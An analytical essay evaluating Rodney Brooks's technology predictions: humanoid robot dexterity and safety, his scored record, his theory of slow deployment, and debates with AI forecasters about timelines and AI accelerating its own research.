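The 2018 tables do not mention humanoid robots. Brooks explained in January 2024 that he had left them out because he did not expect them to matter for at least another 25 years. Investors have since put billions of dollars into companies that promise humanoids able to do almost any manual job. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks called the idea that such robots would arrive within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

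Companies make an economic case for humanoids that can take over a person's work without any change to the workplace. Brooks argues that such a robot needs hands about as capable as a person's. Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to achieve that dexterity by training neural networks on videos of people doing tasks. Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data, because a video shows how hands move but not what they feel or how hard they press. Some developers instead have a person steer the robot while it records the movements, but the operator gets little or no sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained this way are accurate to about 1 to 3 centimeters. That is enough to fold a towel, but not to do well on Holson's proposed tests, which include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's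 own hand.

The companies can point out that learning from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and language. Brooks answers that in each case engineers first designed a way to process the data. For example, before a speech system learns, software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed by studying what people need to hear.

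Brooks acknowledges, however, that LLMs became fluent without any experience of the physical world, which researchers had long thought necessary, and that this astonished him too. He could be making the same mistake about robot hands. But text contains the words an LLM has to learn to produce, while video doesn't record the forces a robot has to learn to apply, so his point about data is stronger than a general doubt about machine learning. He is confident that the companies have the wrong data and are trying to learn the wrong thing, at least for the next ten years, but he is less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

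Brooks also objects that large walking robots are dangerous. *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* (Edwards, 2025) quotes his advice to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size one. According to Briefly's summary of the same article, Brooks was once "way too close" to a Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell. In January 2026 he wrote that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight. The cube fits height better, since a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much. Either way, a small robot is safer but too weak to hold up an elderly person. An emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem, because cutting power to a balancing robot may make it fall over.

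The essay set off a "furor" among roboticists, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder and chief robot officer, had taken the opposite view of the human form a few months earlier, calling humanoids "inevitable" in the announcement of an April 2025 talk at Stanford University. He and Brooks agree on more than this suggests. Hurst's research aims to make robots interact physically with the world as well as people do, including giving way when pushed, and he regards new AI methods as powerful tools for this. In March 2026, Quanta Magazine interviewed him and one other roboticist for *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff*.

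Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, is also cautious about what humanoids can do now. She said that all humanoids still have to work in areas closed to people, and called safety the biggest bottleneck, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*. So Agility largely accepts Brooks's description of the present. The dispute is over whether better training and engineering can soon make two-legged robots safe and useful, and Brooks has no decisive evidence on that.

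Brooks also has a commercial interest in whether humanoid robots succeed. His company Robust.AI, where Holson also works, sells warehouse robots on wheels. When Brooks sought funding, some investors asked why he bothered, since they expected humanoids to take over most human jobs in two years. Robust.AI has republished his January scorecard on its website as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026). It also promotes a *New York Times* profile by Tim Fernholz, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, that features his criticism of humanoids. Brooks's claims about what no robot has demonstrated are the easiest to trust, because a rival could refute them with one good public demonstration.

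### Five predictions for 2036

Brooks posted his five newer predictions on social media in March 2025 and repeated them three weeks later on his blog, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

| Subject | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will simulate physical systems directly, mainly for materials and physics | Success for a general-purpose quantum computer |
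| Self-driving cars | Waymo and Zoox will determine whether the technology succeeds in the US | Another company becoming a major operator |
| Humanoid robots | Dexterity in deployed robots will remain "pathetic" beside human hands; walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanical systems | Ordinary walking humanoids working safely beside people |
| Neural computation | Several alternatives to today's artificial neurons will emerge, but no clear winner | A clear winner, or no serious alternatives |
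| LLMs | Explaining which data led to which outputs will be key to good products, and other mechanisms will keep the models "boxed in" | Good products that lack both |

The safety half of the humanoid prediction is fairly easy to check, for example by seeing whether regulators allow walking robots to share a workspace with people. Brooks could still argue that a successful robot used a new kind of mechanical system. The dexterity half is much vaguer, and Brooks made it vaguer in January 2026 by adding that dexterity "may improve markedly" and remain pathetic. He also expects companies to put wheels on their robots and still call them humanoids, so a popular humanoid in 2035 might not count against him.

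The LLM prediction grew out of experiences like Brooks's first attempt to use ChatGPT, when it gave him detailed instructions for Apple software functions that did not exist. He now sees progress in coding assistants and in Google's Gemini, which links to its sources. The links help readers check an answer, but they do not show which training data produced it, which is what Brooks said would be key.

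The idea of boxing models in has done better. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs that a separate program can check for the model's mistakes, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But it will be hard to say when the whole prediction has failed, because Brooks limited it to uses of LLMs that are not "annoying/dangerous/stupid", and people will disagree about which uses qualify.

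## The overall record and the dispute over AI timelines

By July 2026, Brooks had graded 34 of the 53 dates in his 2018 tables, including those he settled early. The counts below use the verdicts he stated in words and apply his rules where he stated none.

| Label | Accurate | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Hemming and hawing | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
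| BY | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| NIML | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 34 |

Brooks was right about 28 of the 34 dates, or 82%. He was too optimistic about a freeway lane for driverless cars, a second company launching astronauts, frequent suborbital tourist flights, and a conversational assistant with a long memory. He was too pessimistic about how soon venture capitalists would see through the hype around deep learning. The remaining date is disputed. He expected a driverless taxi service with free choice of stops no earlier than 2032, but Waymo arguably already runs one in San Francisco.

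The total stays at 28 if the taxi service counts as an error and rises to 29, or 85%, if it counts as a success. The percentage hardly changes, but the case matters because only an early arrival could refute the 25 NET and NIML dates. The one clear failure among them is about investors' opinions, so if Waymo's service counts as an early arrival, it is the only technology among them that arrived before Brooks said it could.

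Brooks did worse on predictions that would be wrong if the event came later than the date he gave. Nine such dates have been settled. Four are about what people would say or think about AI, and he marked all four accurate. The other five are about spacecraft or software, and only two of those came true on time.

Brooks could also have more often used light blue, his color for NET dates that held but proved too optimistic. By July 2026, at least five events with NET dates of 2024 or earlier had still not happened: a high-speed lane for driverless cars that communicate, driverless package delivery, the self-parking garage, frequent suborbital flights, and a paid trip around the Moon. If these count as too optimistic, he has 23 accurate dates and nine too-optimistic ones. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic",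 and noted the irony that many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

The tally leaves out predictions Brooks made outside the tables, including several undated ones he added in January 2023. These included predictions that LLMs "may find a niche" but their novelty would wear off, and that all existing cryptocurrencies would fade away and lose their remaining value. Three years later he congratulated himself on having left a forecast of Bitcoin's price out of the 2018 tables because he had no expertise in the subject, but he did not mention his 2023 prediction about cryptocurrencies.

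### What probabilities would add

"NET 2032" (no earlier than 2032) doesn't show whether Brooks was 60% or 99% sure. Entrants in forecasting contests state their confidence as a percentage. In the contest described in Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022?* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander and two statisticians asked 508 people for percentages on 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The organizers could rank the contestants because they were all given the same questions.

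One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Brooks gave no probabilities, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose he had been 90% confident that no taxi service with free choice of stops would arrive before 2032:

- If Waymo does not count, and nothing else qualifies before 2032, he scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
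- If Waymo counts, he scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 in either case. This forecast is therefore either excellent or much worse than a coin toss, depending on how "driverless" is defined.

If Brooks had given probabilities, readers could also check whether he was as confident as he should have been. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 24 claims should expect two or three to fail. One of Brooks's 24 settled NET dates failed, or two if Waymo is counted as a failure. That would be a good result if he had been about 90% sure of each date, but two failures would be too many if he had been 99% sure.

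A forecaster can get a good Brier score by answering easy questions. For example, Brooks could have gotten one by predicting that a garage nobody was working on would not be built soon. To show skill, he would have to beat other people's forecasts on the same questions.

### What an outside judge would change

Some readers want Brooks to stop grading his own predictions. In the discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, a commenter called qznc wrote that a credible scorecard should be on a third-party platform such as Metaculus, where people post probabilities on questions with written rules for deciding the answer. Someone would have to set those rules in advance, and Brooks would not decide the result.

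The Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, started by calvinfo, shows the need for such rules. The user bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" over Waymo, citing reports to California that put the company at about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. Another user, strange_quark, replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so these figures leave out remote help. bhelkey then agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would fall short of the level of autonomy Brooks had in mind. The remaining question was how often Waymo's cars need remote help, which the company does not publish.

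bhelkey also objected to Brooks's refusal to count small four-legged robots as able to get around a home. Brooks had ruled them out partly because they are unsafe near children, a condition missing from the 2018 prediction. LeifCarrotson defended him on the ground that these robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it. A third dispute may be coming over flying cars. One user argued that a vehicle from the company Alef already meets Brooks's definition, and another replied that no video shows it changing from a car into an aircraft.

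An outside judge would not have prevented all of these arguments. Someone else writing the taxi question in 2018 could have forgotten to account for remote help, as Brooks did. The judge would then have had to interpret "driverless" years later, though the judge's reputation would not have depended on the answer.

Outsiders can catch factual errors too. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that quantum computers had factored numbers of up to 35 bits, or about 34 billion. A commenter called Strilanc pointed out that the number factored in the paper Brooks cited was 35 itself. The mistake made quantum computers look far more capable than they were, which weakened Brooks's skeptical case.

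A platform would also lose the explanations and adjustments in Brooks's yearly comments, which show, for example, why he came to think that electric cars would catch on slowly. In the same thread, sinuhe69 asked forecasters to state their confidence, but valued explanations and adjustments more than a list of right and wrong answers.

Brooks has returned to the same list of predictions every January and admitted several errors. Few commentators do this. Yglesias (2023), in *My predictions for 2023*, complained that people on the left and the right had made confident claims about politics in 2022 and made almost no effort to address their mistakes when they turned out to be wrong. Marcus, another AI skeptic, has also checked his old forecasts in public. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged that he had been largely right about the limits of generative AI but "flat out wrong" about investors'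 willingness to fund OpenAI. Brooks's record is easier to check than most because he fixed the wording and the dates in 2018.

Newspapers have mostly used the scorecard to counter company promises. The Los Angeles Times introduced the January 2024 edition by saying Brooks was there "to put it all in perspective". In 2026 a column in the Arizona Daily Star used his account of the San Francisco power cut to challenge Waymo's claims about full autonomy.

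### Four time scales

In August 2026, Brooks explained the theory behind his forecasts in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks people go wrong because they see one stage of a technology moving fast and assume the other stages will keep pace.

| Stage | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| New research ideas | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons: first model in 1943, dominant form in 1960, deep learning in 2012, LLMs a decade later |
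| Hype | No figure, but it can spread very quickly | "AI agents": on no San Francisco buses in mid-2025, in nearly all AI advertising on them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale | Home electrification, commercial air travel, shipping containers |

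Brooks says that once an idea works in the laboratory, researchers may make major improvements about twice a year, so the whole field seems to be changing at once. He warns against expecting businesses to change that fast. Copying software costs almost nothing, but some companies wait to see how it works for others, and some don't want to change the way they operate. Hardware also needs factories, supply chains and customer support.

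In a shorter post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his own research. He recalls that in 1985 he and, independently, two researchers in Toulouse worked out how a robot can correct its map when it recognizes a place it has already visited. Hundreds of people then worked on the problem, and the method took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Drones and mobile robots, including those his company sells, now depend on it.

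A reader of the August essay agreed that the cycles are longer than people expect, but asked whether they were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied, "There is no reason to assume that this time is different", and compared the reader to people who believe they have been chosen to see Jesus return. He gave no figures on whether adoption has sped up.

His examples don't settle the question either. He defines deployment as the time from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption, but starts his account of self-driving cars with a talk he heard in 1987 about a research vehicle. This counts decades of research as deployment, though he wants people to keep those stages separate. His scorecards also include a faster case. SpaceX first launched a Falcon 9 in 2010, first reused a booster in 2017, and was launching more than three rockets a week by the end of 2025.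 Brooks can answer that engineers had been building rockets for decades, but then the 20-year rule needs an exception for technologies with a long history.

### Does AI fit the pattern?

More than a billion people use AI, about four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If deployment at scale means a large number of users, AI reached it in far less than the 20 years or more that Brooks gives for software. LLMs had the advantage that people could use them on phones and computers they already owned, but Brooks took that into account when he wrote that software is slow to spread even when the machines already exist.

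Brooks has a better defense if deployment means that organizations have rebuilt their work around the technology. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user but has not changed how a business runs. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly separates progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to change and because people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, gained much more from electric motors once their owners redesigned buildings and work around them.

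Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI itself improving slowly, so the advances of 2026 are easier to reconcile with it than with Brooks's doubts about what LLMs could do. A model that can write a good legal brief may still take years to change how courts and law firms work.

The economic evidence so far fits Brooks's fourth stage. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Most of the money goes on imports, which limits the gain. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". But these figures don't establish that the transformation will take 50 years, because someone who expected it to take 15 could also expect small gains after four.

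### Replies from people who forecast AI

An index of the archive of Scott Alexander's blog, *Rodney Brooks*, lists two mentions of Brooks between March 2022 and July 2023, one of which points readers to the grades he gave his AI predictions. A much fuller reply to his views appeared three years before he made the 2018 predictions, so it addresses his general position and not the dates he predicted.

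In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on Robohub, Brooks told people worried about malevolent AI to relax. He thought that with spectacular luck the next thirty years might produce AI with the "intentionality of a lizard". He also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had predicted no better than anyone else, and many had put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. Brooks concluded that no one knows when human-level AI will come.

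The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Luke Muehlhauser, who keeps a list of such exchanges, names Rob Bensinger as the author. Bensinger accepted that faster computers alone would not produce general intelligence, but objected that Brooks had said nobody knows when it would arrive and then confidently put it far away. Sotala had already made the same point in a comment, writing that the evidence should make people less sure in both directions. Bensinger compared the problem to predicting flight in 1850, when someone could reasonably doubt that airplanes would arrive within 60 years but had no good basis for saying they were centuries away.

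Bensinger also was not arguing that human-level AI was close. In a 2013 survey, leading AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2050 that AI could do most human jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set off much of the debate, thought the researchers gave too little weight to later dates. Bensinger wanted safety work to start early because making advanced AI safe might take longer than building it.

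Some readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, held views closer to Brooks's at the time. One commenter on the post *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* found him "a little glib" but agreed with most of what he had written, while allowing for a surprise breakthrough within 25 years.

Bensinger's objection also applies to the scorecard. A NET date rules out an earlier arrival entirely, whereas a probability would have let Brooks express some doubt. But the 2018 tables partly address the criticism, because they replace a general claim that AI is far away with dates for particular machines, and those dates can be proved wrong.

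Brooks distrusts forecasts of rapid change mainly because he has heard so many. In a January 2025 post, he recalled IBM executives' 2011 promise that Watson would soon assist doctors, and deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years. Brooks replied that the world needs more radiologists than ever, although they use deep learning. He also denied that AI was about to replace programmers or scientists. These failed forecasts are good evidence against trusting a confident date, but weaker evidence about what today's systems can do, since these are far more capable than Watson.

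Forecasters who expect rapid change argue that AI can help people build better AI. Brooks's historical examples do not address this argument, since technologies such as shipping containers did not help design their own successors. Bostrom argued that once AI is good at computer science, it will do more and more of the work of improving itself, and faster than human programmers. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, relies on the same idea. In it, AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Brooks could reply that engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still had to do most of the thinking.

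By late 2026 AI was doing part of this research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The effect on overall progress is less clear. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. If the speed-up is real, it will shorten Brooks's research stage first. Companies would still have to reorganize their work, and robots would still need better hands.
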